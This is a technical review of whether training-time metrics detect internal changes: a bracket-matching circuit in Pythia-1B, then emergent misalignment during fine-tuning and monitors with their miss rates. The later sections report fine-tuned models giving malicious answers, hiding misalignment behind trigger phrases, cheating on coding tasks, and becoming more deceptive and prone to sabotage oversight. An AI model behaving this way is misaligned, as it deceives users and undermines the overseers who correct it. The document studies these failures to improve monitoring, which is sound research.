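To test whether a training metric follows a real mechanism, researchers must identify the mechanism by other means and compare the two at many checkpoints. Ji and colleagues did this for one skill, closing brackets, in Pythia-1B. They used interventions to find the components that match brackets, then measured the loss geometry of every attention head and MLP at all 154 published checkpoints and compared it with the effect of removing each component.

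### The task and the circuit

The test strings contain correctly nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ). Each closing bracket must match the latest bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves the task with a stack, a list of open brackets with the latest on top. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly what a network might need to track at each position, such as the nesting depth or the distance back to the latest open bracket. The main test used 128 strings of 128 tokens, with four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. It scored the model at the 5,475 positions where a closing bracket came next.

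Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of these positions. At another 31%, it was an opening bracket, which is often also a legal continuation. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time. Because it acquired this skill gradually, the study can show whether geometry and mechanism change together, but not what share of sudden transitions the geometry would miss.

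The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, or 144 components in total. Ji and colleagues ablated each component by setting its output to zero. They also restored components one at a time to an ablated network until it recovered 80% of the original contrast, which is the difference in score between the correct closing bracket and a randomly chosen wrong one. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to help assign roles to 26 components. Layers in the table are numbered from zero.

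| Role in the circuit | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | All eight heads and the MLP in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs in layers 1–5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the required type of bracket | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Convert that type into a closing bracket | MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs in layers 13–15 |

To check these roles, the researchers looked for small subspaces of the network's internal activity that carry the token, the stack, the position and the answer. Together, the four subspaces span 70 of 2,048 dimensions. When the researchers removed everything else from the outputs of the 24 components that write this information, the network kept 76% of its contrast on new strings. Removing the stack subspace from the components that write to it lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces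 of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

This is strong evidence that the network uses the stack information, though the missing 24% of the contrast means the description is incomplete. The subspace tests used the finished model, so they don't show when the circuit formed. Probes alone wouldn't reliably show this either, because a linear probe could already read the nesting depth fairly well from the untrained network ($R^2$ = 0.86). Only the distance to the latest open bracket clearly became readable through training, with its $R^2$ rising from 0.03 to 0.68.

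### Three measures of a component's geometry

A network in mid-training isn't at a minimum of its training loss, so Ji and colleagues replace the loss with a measure of how far the predictions move from the checkpoint's own when the weights change. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same and positive otherwise, so every checkpoint is at an exact minimum of this measure. The drawback is that the geometry then reflects how tightly the current predictions constrain the weights, whether or not those predictions are correct.

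For a small displacement $u$ of one component's weights, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\sum_i\mu_iu_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. Three summaries of the geometry matter here:

- The **Fisher trace**, $\tfrac12\sum_i\mu_i$, is a measure of average steepness. It shows how strongly the predictions react when all the component's weights move a little at random.
- The **large-temperature count**, $\tfrac12\sum_i t\mu_i/(1+t\mu_i)$ with $t=10^6$, is the earlier formula for finite LLC estimates. Every direction with a curvature well above one millionth adds about 1/2, so the sum is roughly half the number of constrained directions.
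- The **gain Fisher** shows how strongly the predictions react when the component's whole output becomes slightly larger or smaller.

The Fisher trace and the count can differ greatly. Suppose one component has a single direction with a curvature of 1, and another has 100 directions with a curvature of 0.01 each. Both have a Fisher trace of 0.5, but the counts are 0.5 and 50. If the first component's curvature rises to 4, its Fisher trace rises to 2 but its count stays at 0.5.

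The count also depends on the value of $t$. As Ji and colleagues raised $t$ to $10^6$, the count roughly quadrupled with each of the last two tenfold increases, and it grew even faster beyond $10^6$. It never leveled off, so they could not say they had counted all the constrained directions.

They confined their random displacements to a region where the model's predictions hardly change, with divergence of at most 0.02 nats and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. For small displacements in this region, the quadratic formula was typically accurate to within 0.04%. An LLC estimate there therefore adds almost nothing to ordinary curvature, although singular learning theory is mainly of interest for losses that curvature alone can't describe.

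### How closely geometry follows causal effects

Ji and colleagues compared changes in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the component's ablation effect, the divergence caused by setting the component's output to zero. They used partial rank correlations to control for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For the count and the gain Fisher, they also controlled for the Fisher trace.

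To test whether a measure gives any information about a particular component, they also paired that component's geometry with the ablation effects of other components, or with the median effect across the network. The table gives the median correlations.

| Ablation effects compared with the geometry | Fisher trace | Count | Gain Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
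| Median of all components | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| A random other component's | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Own, for the 26 circuit components | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Own, for the other 118 components | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The Fisher trace has a correlation of 0.51 with a component's own ablation effect, and the correlation is positive for 97% of components. Testing 33 of the components on a second set of bracket strings gave nearly the same result. But the correlation with the network's median effect is almost as high, at 0.50, so the Fisher trace mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares. It still carries some component-specific information, because the traces of 82% of components matched their own ablation effects better than they typically matched those of other components.

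The Fisher traces of different components also rise and fall together, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs. If every pair had exactly that correlation, one common curve would account for about 91% of the variance in the ranked values. Ablation effects are much less correlated, with a median of 0.47. The 144 Fisher traces are therefore largely redundant, and their shared trend could easily hide a change in one component's role.

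The count is much more specific to its component, but it tracks ablation effects poorly for the circuit components, which someone monitoring this skill would most want to follow. Its correlation with those effects is only 0.09 for the 26 circuit components, compared with 0.47 outside the circuit. The gap remains when heads and MLPs are analyzed separately. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component's effect grows along directions that the data already constrain, as in the example where the curvature rose from 1 to 4.

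The gain Fisher's near-perfect correlation with ablation is weak support for the geometry of the weights, because both come from scaling the same output. Zero ablation multiplies a component's output by 0, and the gain Fisher comes from multiplying it by a number close to 1, so they should agree unless the response changes greatly between those two values. The gain Fisher is still useful because researchers don't have to decide what should replace the missing output.

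The clearest sign of learning inside the network was that the probe became more accurate at reading the distance to the latest open bracket. Changes in its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with all three measures, with median correlations of 0.01 for the Fisher trace, −0.05 for the count and −0.01 for the gain Fisher. A probe can find information the network doesn't yet use, so the measures didn't necessarily miss a change in what the network could do. But they gave little indication of when that information appeared.

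### Why a change in one component may come from another

A component's Fisher trace can change even if its own weights stay the same, because it also depends on the input the component receives from earlier layers and on how later layers use its output. To separate these influences, Ji and colleagues combined weights from two checkpoints in one network. For example, they could take a head from the later checkpoint and everything else from the earlier one, then measure how much of the change in the Fisher trace this reproduced.

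They did this for 33 components at 28 checkpoints, averaging over the order in which they swapped the groups of weights. Later parts of the network accounted for 44% of the changes, earlier parts for 35%, and the component's own weights for only 21%. Late in training, most Fisher traces rose. For the typical component, the new input explained the entire rise, and the change in its own weights would have lowered the trace slightly.

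These shares are approximate, because parts taken from checkpoints thousands of steps apart don't work together perfectly. Still, they limit what researchers can conclude from a component-level alarm. A jump in the Fisher trace of a head in layer 7 may come from a change in layer 3, so the head that triggers the alarm is only a starting point in the search for the cause.

The direction of the trend can also depend on the units. Ji and colleagues measured displacements relative to the typical size of the weights at the end of training, so a given displacement is the same change in the weights at every checkpoint. For seven components, they also used the typical size at the current checkpoint. The table gives the Fisher trace for two of these components. Head 14:1 is in layer 14.

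| Component | Units | Step 0 | Step 512 | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 11 | Final weight size | 1.072 | 0.323 | 0.048 | 0.161 |
| MLP in layer 11 | Current weight size | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.161 |
| Head 14:1 | Final weight size | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| Head 14:1 | Current weight size | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.050 |

Over the whole run, the MLP's Fisher trace falls by 85% in the first set of units and rises almost sixfold in the second. Head 14:1's trace ends about where it started in one set and at about 50 times its initial value in the other. Both sets of units are legitimate, so the claim that a component became more constrained is incomplete unless it specifies the units.

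### Eight heads that can replace one another

Measuring one component at a time can also underestimate the importance of components that do the same job, such as the eight heads in layer 0. Removing any one of these heads has a limited effect because the others still supply much of the same information, but removing all eight does far more damage than the eight separate effects combined.

A small example from Ji and colleagues shows why geometry can have the same problem. Let two components have strengths $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and let the output be

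$$f(a,b)=a+b-ab.$$

Setting only one strength to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. With $u = a - 1$ and $v = b - 1$, the squared error is $u^2v^2$, which is the loss from the earlier example where each component has an LLC of 0 on its own.

In Pythia-1B, changes in the sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together. Adding up the single-head measurements would therefore have revealed almost nothing about when the group as a whole became more or less important.

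Measuring the group's geometry jointly didn't clearly reveal the redundancy either. At the final checkpoint, the joint LLC estimate was 3.90, which is 5.8% below 4.14, the sum of the separate estimates. The gap is larger than the sampling error, and theory predicts such a gap when constraints overlap. But a gap this small is little indication that the joint ablation would be so much more damaging than the separate ones.

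Ji and colleagues also tested interactions between pairs of components, using a measure of how changing one alters the response to the other. For 43 pairs from the circuit, the median partial correlation between this measure and the interaction in joint ablations was 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for matched control pairs. The difference suggests a real link, but a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the ranks.

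Searching for redundant groups without a hypothesis would quickly become impractical as the groups got larger, because 144 components form 10,296 pairs but about 3.8 trillion groups of eight. Researchers can limit the search to natural groups, such as all the heads in one layer, which would have been enough to find this one. Redundancy spread across several layers would be easier to miss.

### Agreement on natural text

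At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also tested whether removing a component mattered more when its LLC estimate was higher. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the artificial strings (0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs). On brackets in natural text it was 0.16, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 144 components, and among heads alone it was −0.18.

The circuit came from artificial strings, and natural text contains other clues to the next bracket, so some loss of agreement is unsurprising. The natural sample was also small, with 177 closing brackets against 5,493 in the artificial one. The importance of components still carried over to some extent, since ablation effects on the two kinds of text had a correlation of 0.67.

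The drop to 0.16 also depends on the units, so it is not a fixed property of the model. When the researchers moved every weight by the same typical absolute amount instead of in proportion to its tensor's size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. Because changing the units can more than triple the method's agreement with ablation, the method needs a rule for choosing them before anyone knows which choice gives the better answer.

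### What ordinary sampling settings measured

Ji and colleagues tried the usual SGLD sampler before restricting the displacements to a safe region. They ran chains with a standard localization of $\gamma=100$ for five components and for the full model at four checkpoints. The distance between the weights' starting and final values was usually about three to seven times the weights' typical size, depending on the step size. None of the chains ended in the region where the model's predictions hold, and nearly all the estimates were negative.

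The noise is mostly responsible. A chain of 160 steps with a step size of 0.00001 moves each weight by about

$$\sqrt{160\times0.00001}=0.04,$$

which is roughly three times the size of a typical weight in this model. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size would take a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. The pull would then be so strong that the loss would have almost no influence on the samples, and the estimate would mainly reflect the researchers' choice of $\gamma$.

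This doesn't invalidate LLC estimates in smaller networks. With Hoogland and colleagues' settings for their two-layer model, noise and localization alone would move each weight by about 0.1, but whether that disrupts the predictions depends on the size of that model's weights. Researchers should still report how far the sampler moves the weights and how the predictions change, since a stable curve can come from a model that no longer works.

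In an earlier sweep, for example, Ji and colleagues ran the sampler on the full model at all 154 checkpoints with a much weaker pull, using loss on closing brackets. At the final checkpoint, the sampled weights raised that loss from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. The resulting curve correlated at 0.99 with the loss curve turned upside down.

The estimator subtracts the original loss from the perturbed loss. If the perturbation ruins the model about equally at every checkpoint, the perturbed loss hardly changes, and the estimate rises whenever the original loss falls. From step 2,000 onward, this explains at most half of the variation, so the later curve may also reflect something else. Over the full run, though, the whole-model curve nearly duplicates the loss curve and would add little to it as a warning.

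### A thousand steps between checkpoints

Pythia's developers saved the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) notes that there is no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512. From step 1,000 on, transitions less than 1,000 steps apart will merge in any metric, even one without noise.

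The Pythia models processed about 2 million tokens per step, according to Michaelov and colleagues, so each 1,000-step gap between checkpoints covers about 2 billion tokens. Hoogland and colleagues found five stages in the training of a two-layer model, which used about 5 billion tokens in total. Pythia reaches 5 billion tokens at step 2,500, and only two checkpoints fall between steps 512 and 2,500. Models of different sizes don't learn at the same rate per token, but a similar sequence of stages in Pythia could pass almost unrecorded.

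Of the 153 gaps between checkpoints, 142 are 1,000 steps long, and all of those come after step 1,000. The bracket circuit's median correlation of 0.51 therefore mostly describes slow changes over billions of tokens. It gives very little information about the first 1,000 steps, or about whether geometry would change at the same moment as a mechanism that forms within a few hundred steps.

### Whole-model LLC curves for Pythia

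*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) includes whole-model LLC curves on ordinary text for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The LLC rises smoothly with the training step in every model except those with 70 million weights or fewer. The plateau method would find no stage boundaries on a smooth rise.

But the curves cover only steps 2,000 to 90,000. He and colleagues dated the reorganization of the readout to between steps 512 and about 1,600, before the first LLC estimate, so the curves can't show whether the LLC would have detected it. Urdshals and colleagues left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable. They suspect that instability also caused a very large estimate for the 14-million-weight model at step 90,000. A jump in the curve can therefore come from a problem with the training run rather than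 a new skill.

Ge and colleagues found that induction features in Pythia-6.9B formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which is within the range that the curves cover. The whole-model LLC shows no separate change for them. This suggests that the LLC missed a transition but does not confirm it, because the features may have formed too gradually to count as one.

The LLC estimates themselves have some independent support. Urdshals and colleagues rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until its loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Models with a higher LLC needed more allowed values, as theory predicts, and the relationship was nearly linear over selected ranges of checkpoints ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). But both quantities rise steadily during training, so the close fit supports the overall trend in the LLC more than any small feature of the curve.

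The estimates are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that they may be systematically biased. The sampler used adaptive step sizes, so the displacements measured in the bracket study don't carry over directly. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight model took about 3.5 hours on one GPU. At that rate, all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 hours, not counting repeats to measure the noise.

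These curves would probably show little of the bracket circuit even if they included every checkpoint. They used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, so by the earlier formula a direction needs a curvature of 10 in the average loss to contribute half its full value. About 1% of tokens in the bracket study's natural-text sample were scored closing brackets, so a direction that matters only for those tokens would need a curvature of about 1,000 on them to contribute that much.

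## A harmful change during fine-tuning: emergent misalignment

Pythia-1B slowly learned to match brackets, a harmless skill. Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can cause a faster and more worrying change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and others have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and car-maintenance advice.

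In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss on the bad examples but also changes the model's answers to everything else. As evidence, they found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Adding its direction to the original model's internal activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

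Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment by asking a model eight open-ended questions many times and having another model judge the answers. Fine-tuning runs often last only tens or hundreds of steps, so researchers can save a checkpoint every few steps and tell when a change happened far more precisely than in Pythia.

### An adapter with one direction

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the simplest setup that produces the effect. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, the adapter. In the smallest version, of rank 1, the adapter changes a single weight matrix $W$ to

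$$W'=W+s\,b\,a^{\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors and $s$ is a fixed scale. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $s(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the output, so $a$ determines how much it adds and $b$ in which direction. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, according to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues. A 14-billion-weight model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

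To find out when the adapter changed direction, Turner and colleagues compared each learned vector $v_t$ with its values five steps earlier and later:

$$\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if its path turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses. They found a sharp turn, which they linked to an abrupt change in behaviour. They also found a clear peak in the gradient norm, a whole-model metric that measures the length of the gradient over all the trainable weights.

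A later attempt to reproduce these signals had less success. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, but the gradient norm had only one peak within a phase, near step 200, and they call this peak spurious. The adapter's path also turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but they saw no link between this turn and the misalignment scores. The cosine had several peaks and troughs in all three phases.

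This test differs somewhat from the original because Rao and colleagues compare the turn in a rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a rank-32 adapter. They show gradient norms only for the rank-32 adapter. The cosine is also hard to interpret when learning slows. If the remaining steps are mostly noise, successive movements point in unrelated directions and the cosine approaches 0, even though the adapter isn't learning anything new. The researchers left out very small movements, which reduces this problem.

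### Whether the loss changes at the same time

Within a single run, training loss can be a rough guide to misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell. When they fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, no schedule produced a model that was clearly better aligned at the same or lower loss. In some runs, however, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

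The timing of misalignment seems to depend on the training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with two random seeds each and saved a checkpoint about every five steps. Training on insecure code produced misalignment in seven of the model–seed combinations. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, these seven had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. With reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, after learning an average of 39% of the task.

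Most of the fall in loss may therefore happen before a model trained on insecure code becomes misaligned. But the 93% figure may partly reflect the statistical test. Schreiber and Goldstein date misalignment to the point when the difference from a model trained on secure code becomes statistically significant, so they would date a gradual change late even if it began early.

### Order parameters for behaviour

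A change in behaviour can also involve much more than alignment. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) measured how the whole distribution of a model's answers changed during fine-tuning, and how much of that change came from particular aspects of the answers, such as how aligned or how wordy they were. It calls these aspects order parameters, a physics term for a simple quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, such as the density that separates water from steam. Each order parameter is described in plain English, and a language model rates every answer on it.

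An earlier work by some of the same researchers shows how such a comparison can work. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) use a measure that, for two checkpoints with answer probabilities $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, comes to

$$D=\frac12\sum_x\frac{\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)^2}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

It is 0 if the two checkpoints answer identically and 1 if they never give the same answer. Researchers can also calculate it after sorting the answers into groups, such as aligned and misaligned. Sorting discards information, so the grouped value can't exceed the full one. The grouped value divided by the full value is the share of the total change that the order parameter captures.

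If the share of misaligned answers rises from 0 to $r$, the grouped value is $r/(2-r)$, or about 0.03 for a rise to 6%. If the model's style has also changed so much that every answer is recognizably new, the full value is 1, and the dangerous shift in alignment accounts for only about 3% of the total change.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch found a share of about 3% for alignment, which declined last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Arnold and Lörch also found that the behaviour changed later than the gradient-norm peak suggested. An early peak could be a useful warning, but it may mark the larger change in style instead of the harmful one. If so, harmless fine-tuning could produce a similar peak.

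### Miss rates for harmful checkpoints

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of a miss rate. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and checked each one every ten steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its coherent answers were misaligned. They trained monitors on four datasets and tested them on three others, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

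Their own monitor tracks seven directions in a model's internal activity. To find each direction, they instructed the original model to show a trait, such as honesty or power-seeking, or to show its opposite, and took the average difference in activity between the two. At every checkpoint, they measured how far the activity on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. The table compares this monitor with others that each use a single number. All of them predict the misalignment rate with the same type of statistical model, a random forest.

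| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the adapter's weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the overall shift in internal activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the main axis of the trait space | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Movement along all seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The choice of directions matters, since seven random directions missed 43.9% on average and seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. A control experiment with advice on extreme sports supports this. Fine-tuning on safe advice moved Llama's activity 72% as far as fine-tuning on dangerous advice did, but in all four models misalignment stayed below 0.5% with safe advice and reached 7–26% with dangerous advice.

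The result for training loss needs some caution because the monitor used the level of the loss, which may differ between a dataset of number sequences and one of financial advice even when the model is equally aligned. The shape of the loss curve within a run might be a better signal. The comparison also doesn't include the gradient norm, which Turner and colleagues found to peak.

These figures are shares of checkpoints, not of transitions. The 217 dangerous checkpoints come from only 24 runs, so a monitor that detected every transition one checkpoint late would miss 24 dangerous checkpoints, or 11%. A monitor can also miss almost no dangerous checkpoints and still give no advance warning. In four runs, the seven-direction monitor raised its alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold. In 16 it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint, and in four it did so later. Nghiem and colleagues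 therefore recommend it for deciding when to run a full behavioural test.

The detector also needs training examples of the danger it is supposed to find. When trained without any of the harmful-advice datasets or the extreme-sports dataset, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

### Why this is an easy case for whole-model metrics

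Whole-model metrics should work best in a case like this, because the adapter has few trainable weights and most of what the model learns during the run is the one narrow lesson in the data.

The number of weights matters because the gradient norm combines contributions from every part of the network:

$$\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2+\dots}$$

If a run trains only one component and that component's gradient doubles, the norm doubles too, but if it trains 100 components with equal gradients and one of them doubles, the norm rises by only 1.5%. Pretraining and full fine-tuning both update all the weights. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitors to fully fine-tuned versions of the same models, the share of missed checkpoints rose to about 22%. This seems to be mainly because movement along the trait directions levelled off within ten steps instead of about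 60.

Pretraining also lacks a single narrow dataset. Arnold and colleagues found that Pythia's answers to different prompts changed at different points in training, so a harmful change would be one of many. Broad reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at many kinds of task, has the same problem. The model being trained also generates the answers it learns from, so the gradient norm can change because those answers change.

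Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning too, but each of their runs rewarded bad answers in just one domain. Another model, which learned during training to cheat on real coding problems, scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Emergent misalignment may not always involve the same internal change. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research in which models trained on different bad datasets converged on a shared representation of misalignment. In the trait space, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found no general misalignment direction that transfers between models. Even if each run has one main change, a monitor developed on one model may therefore track the wrong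 direction in another.

### Harmful data in a larger mixture

In ordinary training, harmful examples would probably be a small part of the data, so their effect on an average would be diluted, like that of a rare skill. Suppose harmful examples make up 5% of a mixture, and the average gradients of the harmful and harmless examples are equal in length and at right angles. If the harmful gradient doubles in length, the norm of the total gradient rises by only 0.4%.

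A finer measure can detect effects of bad training data that the behavioural test misses. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad data. The share needed to raise the misalignment score above zero was between 25% and 75%, depending on the domain, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%. However, the team had found this feature in models that were already misaligned, so the result shows what researchers can detect once they know what to look for.

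A low score on the usual questions can also hide misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Even models trained on only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers under that prompt.

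This effect can occur without diluting the harmful data with harmless examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained only on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 0% of the time without a trigger phrase and 22.8% of the time with one.

The share of bad examples also does not fully predict how much harm they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced misalignment to individual training examples and found that some contribute much more than others and that the most influential ones differ between models.

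These mixture experiments compared finished models, so they don't show whether the loss or gradient norm would have changed during training. Testing that would also require a broader measure of behaviour than the usual questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two fine-tuned models scored zero on those questions, although one had shifted by 0.18 on a measure of discrimination and the other by 0.31 on a measure of deception. Researchers using only the usual questions would have found no transition in either model, so they couldn't have checked whether training metrics missed one.

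## What miss rates mean for claims of early warning

Fine-tuned models can score zero on the usual questions and still have changed for the worse, so researchers want a warning that doesn't depend on choosing the right behavioural test. Some hope the geometry of the loss could provide one, if it changes before a new capability or goal shows in the model's behaviour. Timaeus, a research organisation that develops such methods, wrote in *announcing timaeus* that detecting and understanding phase transitions "could pave a road to evaluation tools" for keeping models from developing dangerous capabilities, values or behaviours. It was still testing the assumptions behind this idea and warned that success wasn't guaranteed. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an outside summary of the field, gives a more ambitious aim of predicting when dangerous capabilities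 will emerge and intervening against deceptiveness or misaligned values as early as possible.

In 2023, the programme's founders also described a more modest use for transitions, which would help evaluators decide when to run their tests and where in the network to look. They concede that some dangerous capabilities may develop without a phase transition, but want to start with those that do show one, because nobody can anticipate them. One supporter adds that networks change slowly between transitions, so observers have time to see where behaviour is heading. This only works for behaviour that someone is measuring, since a capability that grows slowly on rare inputs can be as hard to see in an average as one that appears suddenly.

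### Four conditions for a warning

A metric gives a useful warning of a new capability or goal only if all of the following hold:

- The capability or goal develops in a transition.
- The transition leaves a mark on the metric.
- The mark comes early enough for someone to act.
- Someone can tell what the mark means.

If each condition held 80% of the time when the conditions above it did, only 41% of new capabilities and goals would produce a useful warning. The miss rate measures only how often a transition fails to show up in the metric. Even a metric that never missed a transition might not have flagged bracket matching in Pythia-1B, because that skill developed gradually. A change in a metric can also be hard to interpret. In the same model, the Fisher trace of one component often changed because of other components. In fine-tuning, a peak in the gradient norm may reflect a change of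 style.

*Early warning signals for capabilities during training* argues from physics that how early a mark comes may depend on the type of transition. We can picture the network as a ball in a valley with curvature $\kappa$. After a small push, the ball takes a time proportional to $1/\kappa$ to return, and random noise spreads its position with a variance also proportional to $1/\kappa$. Before a second-order transition, the valley flattens. If $\kappa$ falls to a tenth of its value, the recovery time and the variance both grow tenfold, and an observer can measure either. In a first-order transition, another valley becomes more favourable while the ball's own valley keeps its shape, so the ball's movement gives no warning that it is about to leave.

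Watanabe's free energy formula describes jumps of the second kind, between separate regions of weight space. The theory behind the LLC therefore gives no reason to expect early warning.

Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a warning signal based on examples whose losses begin to fluctuate together. They reason that a new capability affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should become coordinated before the capability works. They record the losses on a fixed set of examples over a window of training steps, calculate the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and treat a rise in the variance among those eigenvalues as the warning. If the losses on four examples fluctuate independently, each with a variance of 1, all four eigenvalues are 1. If the losses move in unison with the same variance, the eigenvalues are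 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance rises from 0 to 3.

According to the post, the signal worked for grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment without tuning, but nearly all the tests used transitions whose timing the researchers already knew. The signal also misses any change that doesn't affect the chosen examples.

### Forecasts of a capability researchers already understand

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective, as is nearly all other evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour. Researchers usually study the finished mechanism and then search earlier checkpoints for signs of it, which someone monitoring a new run cannot do because they have no finished mechanism to study.

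*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports prospective forecasts of one capability, based on an attention pattern rather than the LLC. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. An alarm went off when a first-layer head attended strongly enough to the previous token, an early step towards an induction circuit. The event being forecast was the point at which the network became at least 2 nats better at predicting repeated sequences. The alarm came before the event in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, and the events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

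Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. The event fell within the rule's 300-step forecast window in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

Training loss ranked the original 30 runs by event time just as well, and both methods had a rank correlation of 0.977. But even with the best threshold, which Howe chose in hindsight, the loss gave a median of only 50 steps' notice. A whole-model metric can therefore mark a transition clearly and still be nearly useless as a warning. This was also a favourable case for the loss, because repetition was common in the training data and induction lowered the loss on much of it.

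The forecasts depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a rule that predicts the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step number. In a further blind test, the events in all five runs fell within this range. But the range is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it covers 1,375 steps, while the earliest and latest events in the original 30 runs were only 1,750 steps apart.

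The alarm also failed in a language that Howe designed to cause false alarms, where attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction. It went off in all 10 runs in which the network couldn't learn induction. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well eliminated these false alarms and still gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. But with only 10 such runs, the combined test's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

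Howe points out that Hennick and Corlouer report neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate for their signal. In Howe's own grokking experiments, a different spectral signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning but failed a confirmation test. It raised false alarms and had largely been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure.

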